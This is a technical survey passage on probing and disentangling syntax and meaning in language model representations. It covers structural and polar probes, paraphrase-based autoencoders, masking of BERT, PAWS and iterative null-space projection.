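The two parts of this loss conflict. In "big red dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same type of relation. If both are one step from "dog" in the same direction, they are at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. For squared distances to match tree distances, every link in a sentence needs its own direction, but the polar probe's loss pushes links of the same type to share one. The conflict seems to do little harm in practice, because the polar probe recovered undirected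 links about as well as the structural probe did.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested BERT-large and two decoders from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probe worked best at layer 16 in all three. When a link counted as correct only if its type and direction were also right, the probe scored 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2 and 60.6% for Mistral. For Llama-2, this was nearly double the structural probe's score. Performance peaked at about 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in Llama-2's vectors.

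BERT-large scored higher than the other two models even though it is by far the smallest. One possible reason is that a decoder's vector for "cat" can't include information from "chases", which comes later in the sentence, while BERT's can.

The team also used AUC to measure how well the angle between two links indicates whether they are the same type. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Space in which the angles are measured | AUC |
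|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Original vectors, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained network | 50% |

The structural probe does worse here than the original vectors. Its subspace suits tree distance but loses some of the information in the original angles about the type of relation, so calling it "the syntactic subspace" is an overstatement. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the original vectors do fairly well because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, which already narrows down the possible relations.

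### Where the tree probes fail

Average scores on ordinary text don't show which links a probe gets wrong. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined the structural and polar probes on the same three models, using 80,000 artificial sentences built to vary one property at a time.

Accuracy fell most when many words separated the two ends of a link. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's.

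A single prepositional phrase also caused errors. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and most of the resulting trees were wrong. Errors were more frequent when the two nouns agreed in number or when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The probe made fewer errors on BERT-large than on the decoders. Hewitt's blog post gave four sentences where BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite several nouns in between. The larger test suggests that those examples were unusually favourable.

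Depth in the tree mattered as well. In natural text, accuracy on links at depth ten was no better than with the original vectors.

How predictable a word was from the preceding text had hardly any effect, which suggests that the probes do not need a sentence to be plausible. With the nonsense words in Jabberwocky sentences, the probes may instead lose information about the individual words, including their usual grammatical behaviour. But Diego-Simón and colleagues used only real words, so this remains a guess.

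They offer several possible reasons for the failures. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which could bias the probe towards short links. The models could also store syntax in a form that no linear map can fully recover, or they could represent it imperfectly. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than distances between the original vectors. Random maps roughly preserve those distances, so they should do about as badly as the original vectors on syntax, whereas for word senses they came close to the trained maps. The case for special directions is therefore stronger for tree structure than for word senses.

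### Learning structure without trees

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted a map that keeps structure and discards word meanings. "Syrup" in "Maple syrup is delicious" has the same role as "networks" in "Neural networks are interesting", so the map should put them close together. "Syrup" has a different role in "John loves maple syrup", so the map should move it away from the first "syrup".

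Training such a map requires many groups of sentences with the same structure and different content. Ravfogel's team had BERT produce them from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences:

1. Start at the left of the sentence and mask the first content word. A fixed list of a few dozen words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", stays unchanged.
2. Take BERT's 30 most likely words for the gap and pick one at random, keeping the part of speech the same.
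3. Put the new word into the sentence and move to the next content word, so that later choices depend on earlier ones and the content drifts away from the original.
4. Repeat the whole process to get six variants of each sentence.

One variant of "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" was "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". Other variants were much worse. One variant of a sentence about giving people "the reviewer right" ended in "to quote comics the way hello", which has no clear structure. The team judged that the average variant was grammatical and similar in structure to the original.

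Each word then gets a vector of 2,048 numbers. For ELMo, this vector concatenates the last two layers. For BERT-large, it concatenates the average of all layers and the output of layer 16, which Hewitt and Manning had found to be among the best layers for syntax. The map f is a single linear layer from 2,048 dimensions to 75, and the language model does not change.

Training compares pairs of words. From one group, the method draws two sentences, the anchor and the positive, and two word positions, such as those of "maple" and "delicious". The anchor vector is the difference between the two mapped words in the first sentence, and the positive vector is the difference between the words at the same positions in the second. A negative vector comes from a different group. With d for cosine distance, the triplet loss is

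e^d(anchor, positive) / (e^d(anchor, positive) + e^d(anchor, negative)).

If the two distances are equal, the loss is 0.5. If the positive is at distance 0.1 and the negative at 1.0, it falls to about 0.29. The loss is therefore lower for a map that brings matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

Because f is linear, f(x) − f(y) equals f(x − y), so any component that both words share, such as the topic of the sentence, cancels out. Shared components also cancel in the structural probe, which uses only the length of the difference. The triplet loss uses only the direction, and the polar probe uses both.

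A randomly chosen negative would usually be too easy, since most word pairs are already far apart. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore searched each batch of 500 examples for the pair from another group that was closest to the anchor. Early in training, this is often a pair with similar words in a different structure, which the map must learn to separate from the anchor. However, the search does not ensure that the structures differ. Two Wikipedia sentences can share a structure by chance, and as the map improves, word pairs from such sentences become more likely to be the closest. Some training steps would then push apart pairs with the same structure.

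### What the map keeps

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the map on 400,000 content words from new Wikipedia sentences. They found each word's nearest neighbour and checked what the two had in common. The full phrase path in the table below is the sequence of phrases that contain a word. For "telescope" in "They saw the moon with the telescope", the path is noun phrase, prepositional phrase, verb phrase.

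| Shared with the nearest neighbour | ELMo before | ELMo after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object etc.) | 58.0% | 69.9% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| Grammatical relation of the word it depends on | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| Full phrase path | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| The word itself | 73.6% | 28.4% | 82.9% | 31.9% |

The correlation between the tree depths of a word and its neighbour also rose, from 0.45 to 0.56 for ELMo and from 0.44 to 0.60 for BERT.

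Before the mapping is applied, a vector's nearest neighbour is usually another use of the same word. This inflates the original vectors' scores, because many words nearly always have the same grammatical role, so neighbours that share a word often share a role too. When the team kept only the parts of speech whose roles vary most, BERT's original score for grammatical relations fell to 47.8%, while the mapped score fell only to 65.2%.

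They also trained a map on an ELMo network with random weights. Neighbours under this map shared a grammatical relation in only 46.1% of cases, a lower rate than for the original ELMo vectors, so the triplet training evidently does not create the structure by itself.

Clustering gave a similar result. The team sorted ELMo vectors into 80 clusters and measured purity, the share of words that have the most common grammatical relation in their cluster. The map raised purity from 36.4% to 48.0%, but with only 10 clusters it raised it from 22.6% to 24.3%. The smaller gain may be partly because the map makes finer distinctions than the labels. In the team's plot, for example, adjectives form separate groups depending on whether they are in subjects, objects or prepositional phrases.

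The last test was practical. If the 75 dimensions contain mostly syntax, a parser should learn from them with few examples. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a standard parser on between 50 and 500 parsed sentences and measured the share of links with the right head and type:

| Input to the parser | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct part-of-speech tags only | 60% | 65% | 71% | 75% |
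| ELMo vectors | 52% | 64% | 75% | 82% |
| ELMo vectors, reduced by a matrix trained with the parser | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ELMo vectors after the syntactic map | 61% | 70% | 76% | 83% |

The map helps most when data are scarce. With 50 sentences, it adds nine points to ELMo, but it is only one point better than part-of-speech tags, so most of its benefit at that size could come from making word classes easier to detect. The result for 100 sentences is more convincing, since the map beats both the tags and the trained reduction by five points. By 500 sentences, its lead over plain ELMo is one point.

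The map leaves some word meaning in place. The share of neighbours that are the same word falls from 73.6% to 28.4%, and some of the remaining matches are to be expected because a word often recurs in the same role. But the published examples also include new neighbours that are different words with related meanings: "allows" for "lets", "studied" for "examined", and "minister" (of a church) for "secretary" (of state). These pairs do not count as lexical matches, so this drop overstates how much meaning the map removes.

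The training data probably explain this. BERT's substitutes have to fit the sentence, so they often resemble the original word, as when "purchased" became "acquired" and "obtained". Training therefore doesn't teach the map to remove the part of the meaning that such substitutes share. Nearest neighbours also reflect only what dominates the distances, so a classifier trained on the 75 dimensions might recover more information.

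### What each method assumes about syntax

The structural probe is trained to recover the syntax trees in a treebank, and treebanks annotate syntax differently. In "went to London", the Universal Dependencies scheme links "went" directly to "London" and treats "to" as a dependent of "London". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, links "went" to "to" and "to" to "London". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which BERT and ELMo scored better with Universal Dependencies in most languages. The models may represent sentence structure more as that scheme does, or its trees may simply be easier to predict.

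Hewitt and Manning chose distances partly to reduce this dependence. Linguists disagree about which word heads certain phrases, but choosing a different head changes the overall pattern of distances only slightly. The probe also appears to find more than the annotation conventions of one treebank. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that, in a multilingual version of BERT, a single structural probe could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages tested.

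The triplet method needs no treebank, but it treats as structure whatever stays constant while BERT replaces the content words. Grammatical roles stay constant, but so do the function words, the sentence length and the position of each word. A map could therefore match many pairs correctly by tracking position alone. The poor result with the random ELMo network suggests that position is not the main source of the gains, though it may still contribute.

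The method also depends on how well BERT captures grammar. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of verbs like "try" and "seem". "She tried to leave" and "She seemed to leave" look alike, but only "tried" gives "she" a role in the event it describes. If BERT swaps one verb for the other, the map learns to ignore this difference. The researchers accept this because they want the structure that language models encode, which may differ from a linguist's analysis.

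The structural probe can use any direction that helps predict tree distances, even one that mainly encodes meaning, and the Jabberwocky results suggest that it uses some of these. The triplet method penalizes such directions. It varies the content words within each group, so directions that encode their meaning make matching pairs less alike and raise the loss. If this works as intended, its map should lose less accuracy than the structural probe when nonsense words replace real ones, but the 2020 experiments tested it only on ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

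## Splitting sentence representations with paraphrases

Ravfogel and colleagues built groups of sentences with the same structure but different words. Paraphrases do roughly the reverse. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was turned down by the committee" express the same meaning in different forms. Suppose we split each sentence's vector into two parts and exchange one part between the two sentences. If we can still rebuild both sentences, the exchanged part needs to contain only what they have in common. Whatever makes one sentence active and the other passive has to be in the part we didn't exchange.

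### Swapping half of a representation

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, turned this idea into a training method. Their model is a small variational autoencoder, not a transformer. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few random quantities, called latent variables, and learns to rebuild the input from them. This one encodes each sentence as two latent variables of 50 numbers each, y for meaning and z for syntax.

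For each variable, the encoder outputs a probability distribution, and the model draws a sample from it. The distribution for y is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It has a mean direction and a concentration around that direction, so y has a direction but no length of its own. This suits a variable that the team planned to compare by cosine similarity. The distribution for z is an ordinary Gaussian. Before it has seen a sentence, the model assumes that y is equally likely to point anywhere, that every number in z has mean 0 and variance 1, and that y and z are independent. Training maximises

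E[log p(x | y, z)] − KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y)) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder assigns the original sentence a high probability. Each KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far a variable's distribution for this sentence departs from its prior distribution, which penalizes storing information in that variable.

In the simplest version, both encoders average word vectors, and the decoder predicts which words the sentence contains but not their order. Only the choice of distribution distinguishes the variable for meaning from the other one in this set-up, so Chen and colleagues added three losses.

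The paraphrase reconstruction loss performs the swap. For two paraphrases x₁ and x₂, it is

−log p(x₁ | y₂, z₁) − log p(x₂ | y₁, z₂).

Let x₁ be "The committee rejected the plan" and x₂ be "The plan was turned down by the committee". The decoder now has to rebuild x₁ from y₂ and z₁. It can get the words "committee" and "plan" from y₂, because both sentences contain them. But x₂ also contains "was" and "by", so z₁ has to encode that x₁ does not. The choice of "rejected" over "turned down" is also missing from y₂. Either z₁ stores that choice or the decoder has to guess, so the swap encourages the model to store some vocabulary in its syntactic variable.

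The swap constrains y more than it constrains z. Any trace of the active form in y₁ is useless for reconstructing the passive x₂, so training tends to remove it. But z₁ is computed from x₁, the same sentence it helps reconstruct, so a z₁ that encoded all of x₁ would make the reconstruction perfect. Only the KL penalty and the small size of z do much to discourage this.

The discriminative paraphrase loss applies to y alone:

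max(0, δ − cos(x₁, x₂) + cos(x₁, n₁)) + max(0, δ − cos(x₁, x₂) + cos(x₂, n₂)).

The cosines compare the mean directions of y for two sentences, δ is a margin, and n₁ and n₂ are sentences that don't paraphrase the pair. The loss is zero when each sentence is at least δ closer to its paraphrase than to its non-paraphrase. The team chose n₁ to be the sentence most similar to x₁ among 20 training batches.

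The word position loss applies to z. A small network predicts a word's position in the sentence from z and that word's vector. The team chose this task because earlier work had found that word order contributes little to standard tests of semantic similarity, which they took to mean that order belongs mostly to syntax. An averaging encoder discards word order, so z can only encode a guess at it based on which words are present.

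### What each variable contained

Chen and colleagues trained the model on half a million pairs from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of paraphrases produced by machine translation. They tested meaning with semantic textual similarity, which measures how well the cosine similarity of two sentences' representations correlates with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. To test syntax, they found each test sentence's nearest neighbour of the same length in a parsed collection, copied the neighbour's parse tree and scored its phrases against the correct parse (F1). A random neighbour scores 19.2 and the best available neighbour 71.1.

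| Training | Meaning, from y | Meaning, from z | Syntax, from y | Syntax, from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 42.7 | 43.2 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| Swap loss only | 57.8 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 26.9 |
| Word position loss only | 49.3 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| All three losses | 65.1 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| All three, recurrent encoder for z and recurrent decoder | 65.5 | 19.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

Without the extra losses, the two variables are interchangeable. With all three losses, y is much better at capturing meaning and z at capturing syntax. The recurrent networks help z most.

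The leakage is uneven. The meaning score of z falls by more than half but stays well above zero. The syntax score of y hardly changes, so on this measure training added syntax to z without removing any from y. Tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another, shows a small loss of syntax in y. The distance between a sentence's tree and its neighbour's rose from 109.3 to 114.6, compared with 121.4 for random neighbours. Chen and colleagues did not claim that the two kinds of information can be entirely separated.

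Individual neighbours show more clearly what y and z each capture. For "you're gonna save her life", the nearest sentence by y was "you will save her", and the nearest by z was "you're gonna give a speech".

These results are limited evidence about subspaces because the two encoders had separate word vectors. When the team gave both averaging encoders the same word vectors, followed by different feed-forward layers, they found it extremely difficult to separate syntax from meaning. The successful model thus learned two representations from scratch rather than finding two parts within one. A transformer's hidden state is closer to the design with shared word vectors.

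### Removing syntax from a pretrained encoder

Huang, Huang and Chang (2021), in *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*, started from a transformer that already mixed the two. Their model, ParaBART, builds on BART, which has an encoder that reads a sentence and a decoder that writes one. They fine-tuned it on about a million ParaNMT pairs. For the committee example, a training step works as follows:

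1. The semantic encoder reads "The committee rejected the plan" and averages its token vectors into a single vector u.
2. A second encoder reads the parse tree of the target sentence, "The plan was turned down by the committee", without its words. The tree of "This book is good.", for instance, becomes "(S (NP (DT) (NN)) (VP (VBZ) (ADJP)) (.))".
3. The decoder receives u and the encoded tree and has to write the target sentence.
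4. A linear classifier, the discriminator, tries to predict from u the proportion of each phrase type in the tree of the first sentence. The semantic encoder learns to make this prediction fail while still helping the decoder.

Because the tree supplies the form of the target, u does not need to encode the form of the source. The tree contains no words, so the syntactic representation starts out with no lexical information. Tests must still measure how much syntactic information u retains.

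Huang and colleagues measured this with three probes. One detects whether two neighbouring words in a sentence are swapped, a task where random guessing is 50% accurate. Another predicts the depth of the parse tree, and the third predicts the phrases at its top level.

| Sentence vector | Meaning (correlation) | Swapped words | Tree depth | Top-level phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged BART vectors | 54.2 | 90.5% | 47.8% | 80.1% |
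| Paraphrase training alone | 73.2 | 83.3% | 46.5% | 83.1% |
| With the target tree | 75.5 | 75.4% | 36.6% | 71.7% |
| With tree and discriminator | 75.9 | 72.4% | 33.9% | 67.2% |

Paraphrase training alone accounts for 19 of the 21.7 points gained on semantic similarity, and it leaves most of the syntax in place. The score on the probe for top-level phrases rises slightly. Most of the syntactic loss comes from giving the decoder the target tree. A vector can therefore improve greatly on semantic similarity while losing little syntactic information, so a high similarity score is not evidence that the two have been separated.

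The final vector still contains a lot of syntactic information. One likely reason is that the discriminator is linear and detects only the proportions of phrase types, while the probes are small nonlinear networks that test for other properties.

Removing syntax should help most when paraphrases differ in structure. To check this, the team split paraphrases from Quora Question Pairs into an easy set, where the two questions' top-level phrases matched, and a hard set, where they didn't. They added the same 1,000 non-paraphrases to each set. A typical hard pair is "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" and "What are some reasons to travel alone?" ParaBART classified 76.5% of the easy set and 72.7% of the hard set correctly. Without the tree and the discriminator, it scored 76.1% and 69.9%. These two components therefore added 0.4 points on the easy set and 2.8 on the hard set, as one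 would expect if they remove irrelevant structure.

### Masks on a frozen network

Fine-tuning BART leaves open whether the original network already had separable parts. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, kept BERT's weights fixed and learned only which of them to use. Their tool is a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros. If a layer computes hW from its input h and weights W, a mask M changes this to

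h(W ∘ M) or (h ∘ M)W,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The first version switches off individual weights and the second switches off coordinates of the hidden vector. Each of BERT's last six layers gets one mask for meaning and one for syntax, so every sentence ends up with two vectors.

The training data combine paraphrases with sentences that share a structure. For each sentence x₀, the team took a paraphrase x₁ from ParaNMT. They made x₂ by letting BERT replace the content words of x₀, as Ravfogel and colleagues had done. If x₀ is "The committee rejected the plan", x₂ might be "The student accepted the gift". With m for the meaning vectors, the loss is

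max(‖m₀ − m₁‖ − ‖m₀ − m₂‖ + 2, 0),

which is zero once x₀ is closer to its paraphrase than to x₂ by at least 2. For the syntax vectors, x₁ and x₂ change places. Another term penalises every entry that both masks keep.

A mask on coordinates projects onto some of the axes. Two masks with no coordinate in common select orthogonal subspaces of that layer. However, the penalty only discourages overlap, so the masks may still share coordinates. A mask also can't single out a direction like (1, −1, 0), which combines two coordinates, so the method could miss subspaces that a linear map would find.

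The team tested meaning with semantic similarity and a probe for whether a sentence contains a particular word. They tested syntax with tree depth and top-level phrases. In their plots, which do not list the scores, the syntax vectors did better than averaged BERT vectors on both syntax tests and considerably worse on both meaning tests. On syntax, these vectors also beat both a version of BERT fine-tuned with the same loss and the 2019 two-variable model rebuilt on BERT. Of the six layers, the syntax masks kept more of the lower ones, and the meaning masks kept more of the higher ones.

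For other pairs of properties, the team did report how much leaked. In film reviews, a vector trained to encode sentiment predicted sentiment with 88.0% accuracy, but a classifier could still recover the film's genre from it 72.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning and adversarial training leaked more (85.5% and 80.3%). The masks reduced leakage substantially but came nowhere near eliminating it, and syntax and meaning are unlikely to separate more cleanly than sentiment and genre.

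The word-content probe is a weak test of meaning. The team created x₂ by replacing the content words, so the training loss directly trains the meaning vector to encode content words and the syntax vector not to. Although the weights stay fixed, choosing which ones to keep is itself a form of training. The comparisons omit masks on a randomly initialised BERT, which would help show how much of the separation comes from BERT and how much from the mask search.

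### Why sentences alone are not enough

Paraphrases and parse trees are laborious to collect, but an autoencoder can't in general discover the split from ordinary sentences alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem states that, for data generated from two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible functions turn these variables into new ones with the same joint distribution, although each new variable depends on all of the old ones almost everywhere.

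A case with two variables shows why this matters. Suppose that every sentence comes from two independent numbers, m for meaning and s for syntax, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

a = (m + s)/√2 and b = (m − s)/√2.

The numbers a and b are also independent and standard normal, and one can compute m and s from them. A decoder that starts from a and b can therefore produce the same sentences with the same frequencies. From the sentences alone, we have no reason to prefer m and s to a and b, even though a and b each mix meaning with syntax.

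A pair of paraphrases can distinguish m and s from a and b. If both sentences have m = 1, but s is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, then a changes from 0.71 to 1.41 and b from 0.71 to 0. Swapping a or b between the sentences would therefore spoil the reconstruction, while swapping m would not, because m is the same in both.

But paraphrases do not determine what the other variable stores. Suppose that y stores the meaning m and z stores s + m, where s is the structure. The decoder can subtract y from z to get s, so the swap still works perfectly even though z also contains the meaning. Sentences with the same structure but different meanings would reveal this, because s + m changes between them and s does not. The triplets in the mask study include such sentences, but the 2019 autoencoder had only the KL penalty and the word position loss to keep meaning out of z, which may be one reason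 some meaning remained there.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors without labels. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the team found no reliable way to identify those models without labels. The theorem allows unsupervised separation to work in practice, but only with an inductive bias, meaning some feature of the model that favours the right solution for the data.

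### Replacing labels with architecture

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020), in *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, looked for such a bias in attention. Their transformer autoencoder turns each sentence into 48 latent variables, arranged in three levels of 16. The decoder attends to these variables much as a translation model attends to the words of the source sentence. Each variable has its own identifying vector, so the decoder can give it a consistent role. They trained the model on 90,000 simple sentences averaging about nine tokens, without paraphrases or parses.

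To find out what each variable did, the team generated 100 sentences and resampled each of the 48 variables ten times per sentence. They parsed the resulting 48,000 pairs and recorded what changed. One variable mainly affected the subject, another the direct object, and a third the later parts of the sentence, including objects of prepositions. For "a girl is holding a ball", resampling the subject variable gave "a kid is holding a ball", and resampling the object variable gave "a girl is holding a baby".

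The verb was harder to isolate. Changing the most influential variable gave "a girl is riding a bike down the sidewalk", which has a new object and an extra phrase as well as a new verb. Felhi and colleagues also found no variable that controlled structure but not content. Their model divides sentences meaningfully by grammatical role, but each of its main variables combines a role with the words that fill it, so the model doesn't separate syntax from meaning.

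Felhi's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023), goes on to present QKVAE, a model meant to separate syntax and meaning into different representations. It relies on the transformer's architecture to do this, again without paraphrases or parses.

### Feeding syntax and meaning into attention separately

Another way to use attention is to give the decoder separate vectors for syntax and meaning and let each affect a different part of the calculation. Yingji Zhang's thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), tests this with Optimus, an autoencoder made from a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder. These models are old by 2026 standards, and an earlier paper on the topic, *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders*, appeared in 2023.

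In attention, linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines the weight between them, and the values are what the weights add up. With Q, K and V for the matrices of queries, keys and values, the modified calculation is

softmax((Q ⊗ z_syn)(K ⊗ z_sem)ᵀ / √d)(V ⊗ z_sem),

where z_syn and z_sem are the vectors for syntax and meaning, d is a scaling constant, and ⊗ stands for a way of combining them with the matrices. In the most successful version, it is simple addition. The syntax vector directly affects only the weights, that is, where the decoder takes information from. The meaning vector affects the weights and also the information itself.

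BERT computes the meaning vector from the sentence. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, computes the syntax vector from the sentence's parse tree. The method therefore uses parse trees instead of paraphrases as supervision. The two vectors together contain 768 numbers, as many as Optimus's original single vector.

The tests used mathematical expressions and short explanatory sentences. On the sentences, the original Optimus achieved a BLEU score of 0.35. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between the original and the reconstruction, and 1 is a perfect match. The score fell to 0.17 with the best graph network and Optimus's standard way of passing latent information to the decoder. Feeding the two vectors into attention separately raised it to 0.65. Both versions had access to the parse tree, so the improvement from 0.17 to 0.65 must come from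 how the decoder uses the vectors.

One reconstruction suggests why. Given "a bee is a kind of living thing", the original Optimus produced "a frog is a kind of amphibian", which keeps a very common sentence pattern but loses the content words. Yingji Zhang conjectures that the meaning vector has room for these words once another vector encodes the pattern.

The thesis measures leakage by training a linear classifier to predict tree depth from each vector. For mathematical expressions, the accuracy is 98% from the syntax vector and 57% from the meaning vector. For the explanatory sentences, the accuracy is 51% and 38%, and the F1 scores are nearly equal at 0.48 and 0.47. The separation is much clearer in mathematical notation, where a small set of rules determines the structure, than in English.

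Another experiment kept the syntax vector fixed and gradually moved the meaning vector away from its starting point. The syntax trees of the generated sentences changed less than those from the original Optimus under the same kind of movement. So the syntax vector influences the output as well as containing information that a probe can find.

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) gives an encoder separate subspaces for positional and semantic information. Position is not the same as syntax, although the 2019 autoencoder used it as a training signal for syntax. The new encoder did better than its counterparts on the syntax, semantics and discourse sections of Flash-Holmes, a collection of probing tasks. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the best conventional version. Separate subspaces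 seem to reduce ordinary performance only slightly, at least for position.

### Meaning or vocabulary?

The paraphrase methods assume that two paraphrases share only their meaning, but paraphrases usually share many words too. In the committee example, y could pass the swap by encoding little more than "committee", "plan" and the general idea of rejection, without encoding who rejected what.

The 2019 results already suggest this. A plain average of word vectors, trained with only the discriminative paraphrase loss, scored 64.8 on the meaning test, while the best two-variable model scored 65.5. Every version of the two-variable model, including the one with recurrent networks, computes y by averaging word vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" therefore get the same y, and only z can encode who bit whom. By design, the "semantic" variable represents which words a sentence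 contains, using word vectors trained to be similar for synonyms.

ParaBART's encoder has access to word order and sometimes has to use it in training. To turn "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat was chased by the dog", the decoder needs information about which animal did the chasing, and a tree without words doesn't provide that. For the committee example, general knowledge is enough, because plans don't reject committees. The amount of information that u has to encode about who did what therefore depends on how many training pairs describe events that could plausibly happen the other way round.

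The hard Quora questions do not test for this, because they differ in structure but still tend to share their main words, such as "reason" and "travel alone". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that 80% of Quora pairs with the same words in a different order are paraphrases, so a model that relies on vocabulary will usually be right about them. They built a dataset in which such a model will often be wrong, with pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which have identical words but different meanings.

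To create such pairs, they tagged the words and names in a sentence, had a language model rearrange those with the same tag, and kept the results that still sounded natural. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Rearranging the words changed the meaning in 88% of the pairs from Wikipedia. To balance the dataset, they added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, which kept the meaning in 95% of cases.

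A BERT model fine-tuned on Quora pairs was over 90% accurate on ordinary Quora questions but only 33% accurate on the PAWS pairs made from them. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same figures, 91.3% and 32.2%. Since 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85%. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, did not learn the task even with the added pairs.

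These models classify pairs of sentences and do not split vectors, so their failure is indirect evidence about ParaBART or the masks. But it shows that a transformer trained on ordinary paraphrase data can rely almost entirely on vocabulary even though it can use word order. More recent retrieval tests have a similar weakness. Saha and colleagues used their meaning subspace for Pythia 410M, a small decoder, to pick out a paraphrase from among 70 sentences with the same template as the original. Those sentences use different words, so a vocabulary vector should do well too.

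Another approach is to use paraphrases that share as few words as possible, which *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) sets out to generate. These pairs would make the swap more informative, because storing the shared words in y would no longer be enough.

Shared structure causes a similar problem. If both paraphrases are active sentences with the same phrase order, swapping y does nothing to remove that structure from y. Even carefully checked data have this limitation. *ParaFusion* (2024) rates the Wikipedia part of PAWS highest in quality among the paraphrase datasets it reviews, but finds that the paraphrases there could vary more in syntax.

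Using word-swapped sentences as negative examples in the discriminative loss would not help the 2019 model, because its y is identical for a sentence and its swapped version however the model is trained. An encoder like ParaBART's could learn the difference, but its meaning vector would then have to encode which noun is the subject and which is the object. A syntactic probe could probably recover some of that information, so the vector would look less well separated on the tests in this section. A low syntax score can therefore mean either that a vector is free of irrelevant structure or that it has lost part of the sentence's meaning.

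## Removing one kind of information by null-space projection

Huang and colleagues removed much of the syntax from ParaBART's vectors by retraining the encoder against a classifier. Null-space projection also starts from a classifier, but it edits the vectors and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It needs labels for the property to remove, but no paraphrases. The edited vectors have as many coordinates as the originals, so researchers can put them back into the network and measure what it can no longer do.

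### Deleting the directions a classifier uses

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called their method iterative null-space projection, or INLP. To remove part-of-speech information, for example, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from the vectors. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per part of speech, and the product Wx gives the scores for a vector x.
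2. Project every vector onto the null space of W. This deletes whatever lies along the rows of W, so the projected vector Px satisfies W(Px) = 0 and the classifier gives every word the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It usually still beats guessing, because other directions also contain some information about the part of speech.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

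After each projection, the vectors have no component along the earlier directions, so each new classifier's directions are perpendicular to the old ones. Together, the rounds are equivalent to a single projection onto the intersection of all the null spaces.

The 2020 experiments concerned gender rather than grammar. In GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with masculine associations from words with feminine ones. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. Gender evidently affects these vectors in many ways that people would not think to list. INLP did not seem to harm general word meaning, since the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings rose from 0.37 to 0.49.

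### Correlated properties on perpendicular axes

INLP can remove semantic information along with syntactic information, even when the two lie on perpendicular axes. Suppose a network represents each noun by two numbers, (z, m). The syntax coordinate z is 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. The meaning coordinate m is 1 for living things and −1 for everything else. Subjects are alive more often than objects are, so out of ten typical nouns, four are living subjects (1, 1), four are nonliving objects (−1, −1), one is a nonliving subject (1, −1) and one is a living object (−1, 1). The two coordinates match for eight of the ten nouns, so their correlation is 0.6.

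In the first round, the classifier for z learns the direction (1, 0), and the projection leaves (0, m) for each noun. Someone who wanted to remove syntax and keep meaning would stop here, but INLP continues because m alone still predicts z correctly for 80% of the nouns, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The second classifier learns the direction (0, 1), and the projection leaves (0, 0) for every noun.

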